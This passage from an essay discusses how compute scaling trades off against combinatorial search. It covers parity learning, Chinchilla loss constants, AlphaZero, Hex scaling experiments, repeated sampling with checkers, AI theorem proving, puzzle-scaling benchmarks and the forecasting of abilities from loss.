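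A smooth loss curve can therefore average over many small combinatorial searches and hide the ones that fail. A skill too hard to learn at any budget tested adds a constant amount to the loss, which a curve fit would include in the irreducible loss. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) suggests comparing models with different structures. If several well-chosen designs approach the same loss floor over a long enough range, noise in the data becomes a more plausible explanation for that floor.

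### Supervising the steps

Intermediate answers can remove the obstacle. Suppose the final answer is the parity of 8 of 100 bits. There are about 186 billion sets of 8, and the final answer alone gives almost no information about which is right. Now suppose the training data also gives the parity of each of four pairs of relevant bits, then of two groups of four, and then of all eight. The learner now has seven small problems, and in each it must find which two earlier values combine to give the next. Each problem has fewer than 6,000 candidates, and because these numbers add instead of multiplying, there are fewer than 42,000 candidates in all.

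Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that, with supervision on intermediate steps, a simple recurrent network can learn the parity of half the bits in a string in polynomial time. They extended the result to every function computable in polynomial time, provided that the training data contains enough intermediate steps. They also cite earlier work in which a language model's accuracy at adding eight-digit numbers rose from about 35% to over 99% when its training included the intermediate calculations.

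Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that a simplified transformer can learn any parity in a single update of its weights if it is given the correct intermediate steps. They also proved that without those steps, gradient methods with limited precision can fail even after a polynomial number of updates. The model can also learn quickly from steps it generates itself, if extra data lets it check them for consistency.

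This leaves the problem of where the steps come from. If people have to write them for each new subject, we face Lighthill's dilemma about borrowed intelligence again. Kim and Suzuki's self-checking model partly avoids it, but they chose in advance how to divide the problem. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) goes a little further. It trains a model on the parity of the first bit, then the first two, and so on, while the model develops its own internal steps. Somebody still has to arrange the problems in a helpful order.

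### What the next improvement costs

The table compares how much more compute each approach needs for one further improvement. The chess figures follow from the branching factor of 35, and the loss figures follow from the fitted exponents.

| Improvement | Compute multiplied by |
|---|---|
| One more half-move in chess, alpha-beta with the best move ordering | about 6 on average |
| One more half-move in chess, exhaustive search | 35 |
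| Loss 11% lower, Kaplan's exponent | 10 |
| Loss halved, Kaplan's exponent | about 1 million |
| Reducible loss halved, original Chinchilla constants | about 91 |
| Reducible loss halved, corrected Chinchilla constants | about 49 |

In the Chinchilla rows, the developer splits compute optimally between model size and training text. Both penalties then fall at the same rate, as $C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, where $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ is 0.154 with the original constants and 0.178 with the corrected ones.

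The figures of a million and 49 differ mostly because they are for halving different quantities. Kaplan's formula has no floor, so a million times the compute halves the whole loss. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, 49 times the compute halves only the reducible part. Most of Chinchilla's loss is irreducible, so that increase would lower it only from 1.97 to 1.89, raising the typical probability of the correct token by about 8%.

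In both search and training, steady progress requires repeatedly multiplying the compute. Halving the reducible loss multiplies the compute needed by about as much as searching two more half-moves with well-ordered alpha-beta. Whether the growth is called exponential or polynomial depends on how one measures progress, so calling search exponential and training polynomial doesn't help much. The compute needed for training grows as a power of the reciprocal of the reducible loss, but exponentially with the number of times that loss is halved.

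The two approaches differ more clearly as the problem gets larger. If a plan needs twice as many steps, an exhaustive planner has to examine the square of the original number of sequences, whereas a model learning from TinyStories needs 3.4 times as much text to use twice as much context. The model's advantage depends on regularities that gradient descent can find a little at a time, and it largely disappears on sparse parity.

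The two approaches also differ in how useful a partial result is. A proof search that stops one step short produces no proof, while a model trained with a tenth of the compute is only somewhat worse. Chess falls in between, since a program can stop searching at any depth and still choose a reasonable move.

A chess program has to repeat its deeper search on every move of every game, whereas a developer trains a model once and reuses the weights. This saving is partly offset because the better model is also larger. By the corrected constants, 49 times the training compute goes with about 7 times as many parameters, so each token takes about 7 times as much compute to process.

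### Objections from cost

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue that exponents this small make it impractical to reach scientific standards of reliability by scaling. They compare language models with Monte Carlo simulation, a scientific method that estimates averages by random sampling. Its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as many samples. With an exponent of 0.1, which they consider generous to language models, the same reduction would take 10 billion times the resources.

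They acknowledge that language is a much harder problem than most simulations. Methods that divide space into a grid also scale badly in many dimensions, and a standard one would have an exponent below 0.1 in any problem with more than 20 dimensions. A text of 100 ten-letter words has about 1,000 dimensions by their count. An exponent of 0.1 is therefore remarkably good for language, but they argue that it is still too low in absolute terms.

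Their calculation has the same weakness as the millionfold figure, since it uses exponents from formulas without a floor. By the corrected Chinchilla constants, a tenfold cut in reducible loss still takes about 400,000 times the compute. A more basic problem, which Coveney and Succi partly concede, is that loss doesn't measure scientific error, so a slow fall in loss doesn't show whether reliability improves slowly. A language model can also pass a calculation to an ordinary simulation program, whose accuracy doesn't depend on the model's exponent.

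They cite GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model that they say improved on its predecessor in writing but not substantially in mathematics or science. This supports their case against relying on larger pretraining runs alone, but it is poor evidence of a wall for language models in general, because reasoning models improved quickly in the same subjects. *Coupled Scaling* argues more cautiously that a wall applies only to a particular task, resource and range of budgets, and may disappear with longer training or a different design.

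The philosopher Toby Ord raised a broader objection in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so with Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists usually consider polynomial growth manageable, but they are usually thinking of powers no higher than 3. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and Ord argues that in most fields, needing such increases for visible progress would count as failure. He calls the scaling laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that labs had already halved the loss once by increasing compute a millionfold, and might manage a second halving but probably not a third.

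The comparison with ordinary algorithms is a little unfair, because the $n$ in an $n^3$-step method is the size of the problem, while Ord's 20th power applies to the precision of the answer. A Monte Carlo calculation needs 100 times the work for each extra decimal place, and scientists still find it very useful. Ord also thinks the Chinchilla results show even worse scaling, because the loss falls more slowly than a power law in compute. But the loss would also do this as it approached an irreducible floor, even if the rest of it followed a power law exactly.

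Ord's answer to the paradox is that labs had a lot of room to spend more, and that a small improvement in a technical score may be worth far more than it costs. A company could rationally spend a great deal on a tiny reduction in loss if the resulting model could do a large share of human work. Ord cites an estimate that training compute grows fourfold a year. At that rate, the millionfold increase takes ten years, while the 49-fold increase that halves the reducible loss takes less than three. Labs can keep scaling for a long time despite poor returns in loss if each model earns enough to pay for the next.

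## Search guided by trained networks

A trained network can also supply the estimates that guide where a search program looks, so people no longer have to write them. This approach had its first major successes in board games.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Go has about 250 legal moves per turn and lasts about 150 turns, which gives roughly $10^{360}$ possible games. It has no equivalent of the piece values in chess, so programmers never found a good formula for scoring an unfinished game. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

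AlphaGo used two networks to reduce the search. Its policy network narrowed the branching by giving every legal move a probability, so the program could concentrate on a few promising ones. Its value network estimated who would win from a given position, which shortened the depth because the program could stop there instead of playing on to the end. A search that considers five moves per turn for ten turns has about 10 million lines to examine.

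DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it through games against itself. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, needed no human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with AlphaZero, a program that starts with random weights and the rules of the game.

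AlphaZero has a single network that gives both the move probabilities $p$ and the expected result $v$. To choose a move, the program explores a series of lines from the current position. At each step it takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,p(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}.$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average estimated result of the lines that began with $a$, $N$ is the number of visits to the position, $n(a)$ is the number of times the program has tried $a$ there, and $c$ controls how much the program explores. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there. When the search ends, the program plays a move it has tried often.

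The formula avoids the danger Marsland saw in dropping moves that merely look bad, because the program eventually returns to neglected moves. After 10,000 visits, an untried move with a probability of 1% would have a bonus of $c$, while a move with a probability of 50% and 9,000 visits would have only about $0.006c$.

The search also produces the training data. AlphaZero plays against itself, and after each game the training program adjusts the weights to reduce

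$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a) \log p(a),$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The final result $z$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and $\pi(a)$ reflects how often the search tried each move. The $(z-v)^2$ term teaches the network to predict results. The other teaches it to guess immediately which moves the search will prefer after looking ahead. The next search then starts from better guesses and finds better moves, which the network learns in turn.

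In 100 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess engine, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. With a minute per move, AlphaZero could examine 4.8 million positions, enough for an exhaustive search only about four half-moves deep. If it considered three moves at each position, it could search 14 half-moves deep with the same number of positions.

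AlphaZero had to run each position through a large network on specialised chips, so examining fewer positions didn't necessarily mean using less compute. Training used another 5,000 chips just to generate games, though AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. Chess programmers complained that the match settings handicapped Stockfish. DeepMind later played 1,000 games under conditions closer to a tournament, and AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. In 2020, Stockfish adopted a small trained network for scoring positions but kept its alpha-beta search, so learned estimates were useful with either kind of search.

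In 1973, Sutherland saw no way yet to get a program to create its own heuristics. AlphaZero later did this for three games. It had exact rules for simulating every move and an undisputed result at the end of each game. Most practical problems lack these advantages.

### A smooth curve on a growing board

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measures how much of the combinatorial explosion remains when a network learns to guide the search. Jones used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Hex is convenient because the board can be any size. He trained about 200 AlphaZero models of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training.

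He rated them by playing them against one another, using the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time. He set perfect play at zero, using an existing program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. For each board size, he then found the best rating any model reached at each level of training compute.

Between random and perfect play, his fitted constants give

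$$\text{Elo} \approx 510 \log_{10} C - 430\,n - 4400,$$

where $C$ is the training compute in FLOP and $n$ is the length of the board's side. Ten times the compute adds about 500 points on any board. A player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three.

At fixed compute, each increase of 1 in $n$ lowers performance by 430 points, and recovering them takes $10^{430/510}$, or about 7, times the compute. Perfect play therefore needs about $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP on the 3×3 board and $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ on the 9×9 board. The compute needed still grows exponentially with the side of the board, but far more slowly than the number of possible arrangements. Going from 8×8 to 9×9 takes about 7 times the compute, but it adds 17 cells, each of which can be empty or hold either player's piece, so the number of arrangements grows by a factor of up to $3^{17}$, or 129 million.

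This experiment shows both smooth scaling and combinatorial explosion. On a given board, strength rises smoothly with compute until play is perfect, but the compute needed for perfect play multiplies with each extra row. That requirement is also predictable, since the formula accurately predicted results on larger boards when Jones fitted it only to small ones. The error shrank rapidly as he added more small boards to the fit.

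Extending the formula to a 19×19 board gives about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, roughly seven times the compute used to train Chinchilla. A board that size is far outside the measured range, and Jones had no perfect player to test against beyond 9×9. Hex also has unusually simple rules, but *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar relationships between compute and strength in the board games Connect Four and Pentago.

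Jones also varied how many positions the trained models searched when choosing a move, from 1 to 512. On the 9×9 board, increasing training compute tenfold allowed search compute to be cut about fifteenfold without losing strength. Jones had expected the same gain in strength to take much less compute from search than from training, because a search has to solve only the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might arise. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a more flexible formula to part of his search data and accurately predicted the rest.

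A developer can therefore buy the same strength through training or through search.

### Many attempts and a checker

Language models offer the same choice. Inference compute, the compute used when a trained model works on a problem, acts as a search budget. A model can use it for a longer chain of reasoning or many separate attempts.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, studied separate attempts. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in published software, an open model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. In many of their tests, coverage after $k$ attempts roughly followed

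$$\text{coverage} \approx e^{ak^b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted negative numbers. A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench figures would reach about 70% at 2,500 attempts. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that these fits are less exact than the scaling laws for training.

Several attempts with a weaker model can also cost less than one attempt with a better model. Five attempts per problem with the open model solved 29.6% of the SWE-bench problems for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

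These gains are useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt. Software tests do this for code, and proof checkers do it for formal mathematics. Brown and colleagues also tried ordinary mathematics questions with no such checker. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct attempt, from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when they chose the most common answer, or had another model choose, accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

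A checker doesn't help if the model has almost no chance of success. One family of small models solved none of a set of programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts at each one. If a solution has 100 steps, for example, and a model gets each step right 90% of the time, only about one attempt in 38,000 will be entirely correct. At 95% per step it is one in 169, and at 99% about one in three. The number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the solution, as in any search, but better training lowers the base of the exponential.

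*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyses how training changes how much repeated attempts at a problem help. In Levi's model, the failure rate after $k$ attempts falls as $k^{-\beta}$, because some problems are much harder than others. If $\beta$ is 0.3, ten times as many attempts halve the failures, and if $\beta$ is 1, they remove 90%. Levi found that $\beta$ rises with the amount of training data until the inherent difficulty of the problems limits it. A developer therefore gains more by putting compute into training while $\beta$ is still rising and into more attempts after that.

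His theory describes a simple linear model with a perfect checker, which is very different from a modern chatbot. He found similar behaviour in two tests with real data, one on images that people label inconsistently and one on school mathematics problems. These results suggest that the rate at which search can replace training varies, whereas it was roughly fixed in Jones's experiment, and that extra attempts may be a poor substitute for training when a model is still weak.

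### Theorem proving after Lighthill

Theorem proving was Lighthill's clearest example of the combinatorial explosion, but computers can check proofs reliably. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small, trusted program checks every step of a proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines Lean with the methods of AlphaZero.

AlphaProof treats a proof as a one-player game. The position is the list of statements still to be proved, and a move is a line of Lean code that simplifies one of them or splits it into parts. The possible moves are endless because a line can introduce any formula, so a language model proposes a few promising ones. The model also estimates how far the proof is from completion, and a tree search uses both outputs. When the search finds a proof that Lean accepts, the developers train the model on it.

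To get enough practice problems, DeepMind used another language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into many millions of Lean statements. Some translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still learn from proving or disproving them. For a very hard problem, AlphaProof generates many variations and trains on them before returning to the original, so it uses inference compute for learning as well as search.

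At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, which brought the combined score to the level of a silver medal. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days. A later system, AlphaProof Nexus, settled nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős and checked its proofs in Lean.

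General-purpose models then went much further. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had produced new results on ten open problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten results cost about $2,000 in tokens.

In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups of results. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model solved or made substantial progress on about 9% of the problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that a single agent working from a single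 prompt produced almost all the results. Most results took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

In three hours per problem, the model could search only a tiny fraction of the possible proofs, so training must have made it very good at choosing what to try. But it didn't solve the other 91% of the problems in that time, and we can't infer from the success rate at one search budget how much a larger one would help.

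A count of published results can exaggerate progress if people choose easy problems. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) therefore looks at lists that mathematicians drew up in advance, such as Ben Green's 100 open problems, though it calls even this a crude measure. It concluded in August 2026, before OpenAI published the 722 manuscripts, that discovery in mathematics had probably accelerated but that the speed-up was hard to measure.

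Lighthill was right that exhaustive proof search would fail, and Haken's theorem still applies to resolution. But a model trained on existing mathematics can now often find a proof by examining only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

### Enlarging puzzles until models fail

Unlike research problems, puzzles come in measured sizes, so researchers can enlarge them step by step and see where a model starts to fail. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) uses logic puzzles about a row of houses. Each resident has a different name, drink, hobby and so on, and clues such as "Arnold is not in the first house" leave only one arrangement. A puzzle with $N$ houses and $M$ attributes has $(N!)^M$ possible arrangements, or about $10^{17}$ for the largest puzzles in the set.

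| Model | Below $10^3$ arrangements | $10^3$ to $10^6$ | $10^6$ to $10^{10}$ | Above $10^{10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o, any of 128 attempts correct | 99.7% | 92.9% | 49.0% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |

On the largest puzzles, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1 did far better than models that answered more directly, even the 405-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-405B. They also beat the 128 separate attempts. An earlier version of o1 solved 17% of the largest puzzles using about 5,300 reasoning tokens per puzzle, while GPT-4o solved 7% with 128 answers, which would come to about 70,000 tokens. A long chain of reasoning can build on what it has already ruled out, much as a SAT solver learns from contradictions, whereas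 each separate attempt starts from scratch.

Lin and colleagues measured a puzzle's difficulty by the number of contradictions a conventional solver ran into while solving it. An early version of o1 used about 400 reasoning tokens per contradiction on puzzles with fewer than 20 contradictions, but above about 30, the number of tokens stopped growing in proportion. They concluded that current models had inherent limits. On the leaderboard for the same puzzles, OpenAI's o3-mini later scored 91.7% overall, against 81.0% for o1.

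A small model can do better still by leaving the search to another program. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) describes a system in which a language model translates the clues into a formal problem and a symbolic solver finds the arrangement. The system solved 97.9% of the puzzles with a 24-billion-parameter model.

A similar experiment caused much more argument. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi with the usual three pegs, where $n$ disks take $2^n - 1$ moves. Accuracy fell to nearly zero at around eight disks, or 255 moves. As the models approached this point, they began using fewer reasoning tokens, even though they had plenty left. Giving them the solution method didn't help. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published by *Communications of the ACM*, the psychologist Gary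 Marcus pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with AI in 1957, though he conceded that many people also fail with eight disks.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment. Some models had written that they were cutting their answers short to save space. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always got it right, though he ran only a few trials. He also noticed that some of the river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people share a small boat, had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. Shojaee's group had marked the models wrong for failing to solve them.

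The objection about impossible puzzles was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues restricted that test to fewer than six pairs. They replied that the models they tested had already failed with three. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable versions only. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It struggled with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences work, so the number of possible moves was a poor guide to the difficulty.

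Output limits explain less of the failures. Lawsen himself estimated that the models had room to write out solutions for 12 or 13 disks, but Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first mistake typically came after about 40 moves. Dellibarda Varela's group asked for only a few moves at a time, and Gemini still failed at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also tested models on the puzzle with a token limit that none of them reached, and concluded that token limits were not the main cause of failure.

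But the Tower of Hanoi hardly tests search, because a simple rule gives every move. It mostly tests whether a model can follow that rule hundreds of times without a mistake. A model that gets 1% of moves wrong would finish five disks 73% of the time and eight disks only 8% of the time, which looks like a sudden collapse even though its error rate per move hasn't changed. This doesn't explain why the models reasoned less on harder puzzles, but it suggests making each move more reliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) split the 20-disk puzzle into single moves, had a language model choose each move several times, and took a vote. The system completed more than a million moves without an error.

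Newer models start to fail on harder problems, and less abruptly. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on increasingly complex problems. GPT-5 Pro succeeded about 80% of the time and almost never collapsed, though average scores across all models still fell as complexity rose. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 stayed nearly perfect on even the longest problems in one set of logic proofs, while most other leading models fell below 40%. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 was the first model to solve all 16 mazes in the hardest group.

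More inference compute accounts for some of these gains. GPT-5.2 solved 1 of the 300 puzzles in *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) without reasoning and 81 at the highest reasoning setting. It might have solved more, since 35% of its requests at that setting failed before it gave an answer. Many of the larger puzzles were not solved by any model, and *Message Passing Enables Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that leading models couldn't handle larger Sudoku grids without tools.

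These tests don't include the models behind OpenAI's mathematics results, so the current limits are probably higher than the tests suggest. They also don't measure, as Jones did for Hex, how much more compute a model needs for each increase in puzzle size. We therefore know that the point of failure has moved, but not how much compute it would take to move it again.

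## What a loss figure says about ability

People want language models to produce working programs, correct proofs and useful answers, so a forecast of loss is much more helpful if it can also be used to predict how well a model will do this.

A model can reliably give the right token after "348 + 275 =" a high probability only if it can add, and something similar is true of text that depends on chess, grammar or medicine. So when loss falls on a large collection of text, some of the improvement probably comes from abilities like these. But loss is an average over every token, and predicting most tokens doesn't require such abilities. Many are easy to guess, and others, such as variable names in a program, depend on the writer's taste.

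### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose a task has twenty steps, a model has to get all of them right, and its mistakes are independent. If its loss on each step is $\ell$, it gets a step right with probability $e^{-\ell}$ and the whole task right with probability $e^{-20\ell}$. Suppose also, as in the table, that $\ell$ halves whenever compute grows tenfold, which is a power law with an exponent of about $-0.3$.

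| Relative compute | Loss per step | Accuracy per step | Success on all twenty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 61% |

On a test of 100 such tasks, the first two models would very probably score zero and the third about 2. A researcher with only those results would see almost no progress. The next two models would score about 14 and 37, although the loss per step halves from each model to the next across all five.

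The improvement can also have very little effect on the overall loss. If each task takes 1,000 tokens and predictions improve only on the twenty decisive ones, the average loss falls by 0.003 from the third model to the fifth, while success rises from 2% to 37%.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues described such jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), calling an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. GPT-3's accuracy on short arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. On the MMLU exam questions, models trained with about $10^{22}$ FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models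 trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) attributed apparent jumps in ability to the way tests are scored. An exact-match score gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When they measured how far GPT-3 models' answers were from the correct ones, the results improved smoothly with model size. Larger test sets also showed that the smaller models were sometimes right, but too rarely for a small test to detect. Over 92% of the jumps they found on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under two scoring methods that give no partial credit.

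The two groups agreed on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already reported that on six BIG-Bench tasks, loss fell even among models whose accuracy stayed near chance.

Scoring explains many of the jumps, but probably not all. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of several sizes on the same text. Models with equal loss got about equal scores, whatever their size. On some tests, however, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. The parity networks that Barak and colleagues trained are a clearer exception, because their error itself stayed flat for a long time and then dropped.

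It may not matter much to a forecaster whether a jump in measured ability comes from the scoring. Someone who needs a correct sum wants to know which model will first produce it, and a smooth curve of the number of wrong digits helps only if it can be used to predict that.

Loss is harder to convert into a score on multiple-choice tests. In 2024 Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that a model's choice also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options. If the probability of the right answer rises from 30% to 35% while that of one wrong answer rises from 25% to 40%, the model now gets the question wrong even though its loss on the right answer has fallen. Loss on the correct text doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided.

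Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to partly predict a jump in ability. They gave small models extra training on examples of the task, which made the jump appear at a smaller size. By varying the number of examples, they could estimate where it would appear without the extra training. This worked up to about four times the compute of the models they had used, which is useful, but the best loss forecasts extend much further.

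### Forecasting scores before training

OpenAI also tried to forecast ability before it finished training GPT-4, alongside its successful prediction of the model's loss. It used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and fitted

$$-\text{average of } \log(\text{pass rate}) = \alpha C^{-k}$$

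to the results, where the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. The forecast was very accurate for the group that OpenAI chose to show. It reported that the others did almost as well, except that GPT-4 fell short of the forecast on the easiest problems.

Taking the logarithm helps here for the same reason as in the twenty-step example. The success rate there is $e^{-20\ell}$, so its logarithm is $-20\ell$, which halves in size with each tenfold increase in compute. A plot of the logarithm therefore shows no jump. But the method needs small models that succeed at least occasionally, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. It therefore works worst on problems that no existing model can solve, which are where a new ability would appear.

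*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast Llama 3.1-405B's accuracy on a set of school science questions. Meta first used training compute to predict the model's loss on the correct answers. It then converted that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to smaller models and the older Llama 2 family. The forecast extrapolated over more than three orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly too low.

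Two successes chosen by their developers don't show how often this works. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) looked at 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, whose models had between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters. After a simple transformation, the score followed a straight line against loss on 18 of the tasks, or 39%. On the rest, the scores were noisy, had no trend, rose and fell, got worse as loss fell, or stayed flat and then jumped. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

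I would not read 39% as the success rate for today's largest models, because many of the models in that collection were too small to beat guessing on many of the tasks.

Gadre and colleagues had more success predicting an average. Using runs with a twentieth of the compute, they predicted larger models' average error over 17 tasks on which a small model already did clearly better than guessing. Averaging hides the irregular tasks, so a forecaster can know roughly how good the next model will be overall and still be wrong about how well it will do on any particular task.

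### OpenAI's levels of loss

Pachocki's November 2026 chart of losses on OpenAI's own code also pairs some of the losses with an ability. He uses the term perplexity, which is the exponential of loss and can be thought of as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists all the values. The probabilities below assume, as the report does, that OpenAI used natural logarithms.

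| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability on OpenAI's chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.913 | 40% | Better answers after thinking first |
| GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | 42% | Practical programming |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | 44% | Expert cybersecurity |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% | Solving a Millennium Prize problem |
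| Unnamed internal model | 0.732 | 48% | None given |

A fluent chatbot and a model that solves famous problems in mathematics differ by ten percentage points in the probability they typically assign to the actual next token. The gap is larger over a whole passage because the token probabilities multiply. If one model's loss is 0.225 lower than another's, it assigns a typical passage of 100 tokens a probability $e^{22.5}$, or about 6 billion, times as high.

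Pachocki reports that on OpenAI's internal test of unsolved mathematics problems, major results began to arrive one after another once the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Such results did not depend on loss alone. In September OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids, that used about 10,000 copies of an internal model working as agents. A single agent with the same loss might not have solved it.

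Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, objected that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Mowshowitz quotes him when discussing the chart. The objection is strong, because OpenAI added the labels after seeing what the models could do, and no one could have inferred expert cybersecurity from the number 0.828. The HumanEval forecast is not a counterexample, because OpenAI had chosen the test in advance and its smaller models could already solve some of the problems.

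Pachocki expects still more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and thinks current tests may not cover them. The internal model's loss is only 0.032 above the top of that range.

He favors loss because tests go out of date. Today's tests would reveal almost nothing about GPT-2 or GPT-3, and GPT-4 came close to full marks on the tests used when those models were new. Loss on a fixed sample remains usable for all of these models. Raschka adds that loss measures prediction rather than success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well it still tracks the performance people perceive.

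OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small, and Toby Ord has suggested that testing on code may make recent models look better than they are, because developers now emphasize code more in training. Ivanov tested this concern on models with public weights, using web pages, code and miscellaneous text that all appeared after the models' training data ended. His main result hardly changed with the type of text. But he averaged over several datasets of each type, while OpenAI's chart depends on one company's code. Losses on Ivanov's individual datasets did not always agree as closely as the averages did.

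### The same loss and a higher score

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives ability a scale of its own. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the questions together. In its usual form, the chance that a model with ability $\theta$ gets an item of difficulty $b$ right is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}},$$

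where $a$ describes how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A model can therefore get a score even if it has taken only some of the tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixes the scale at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

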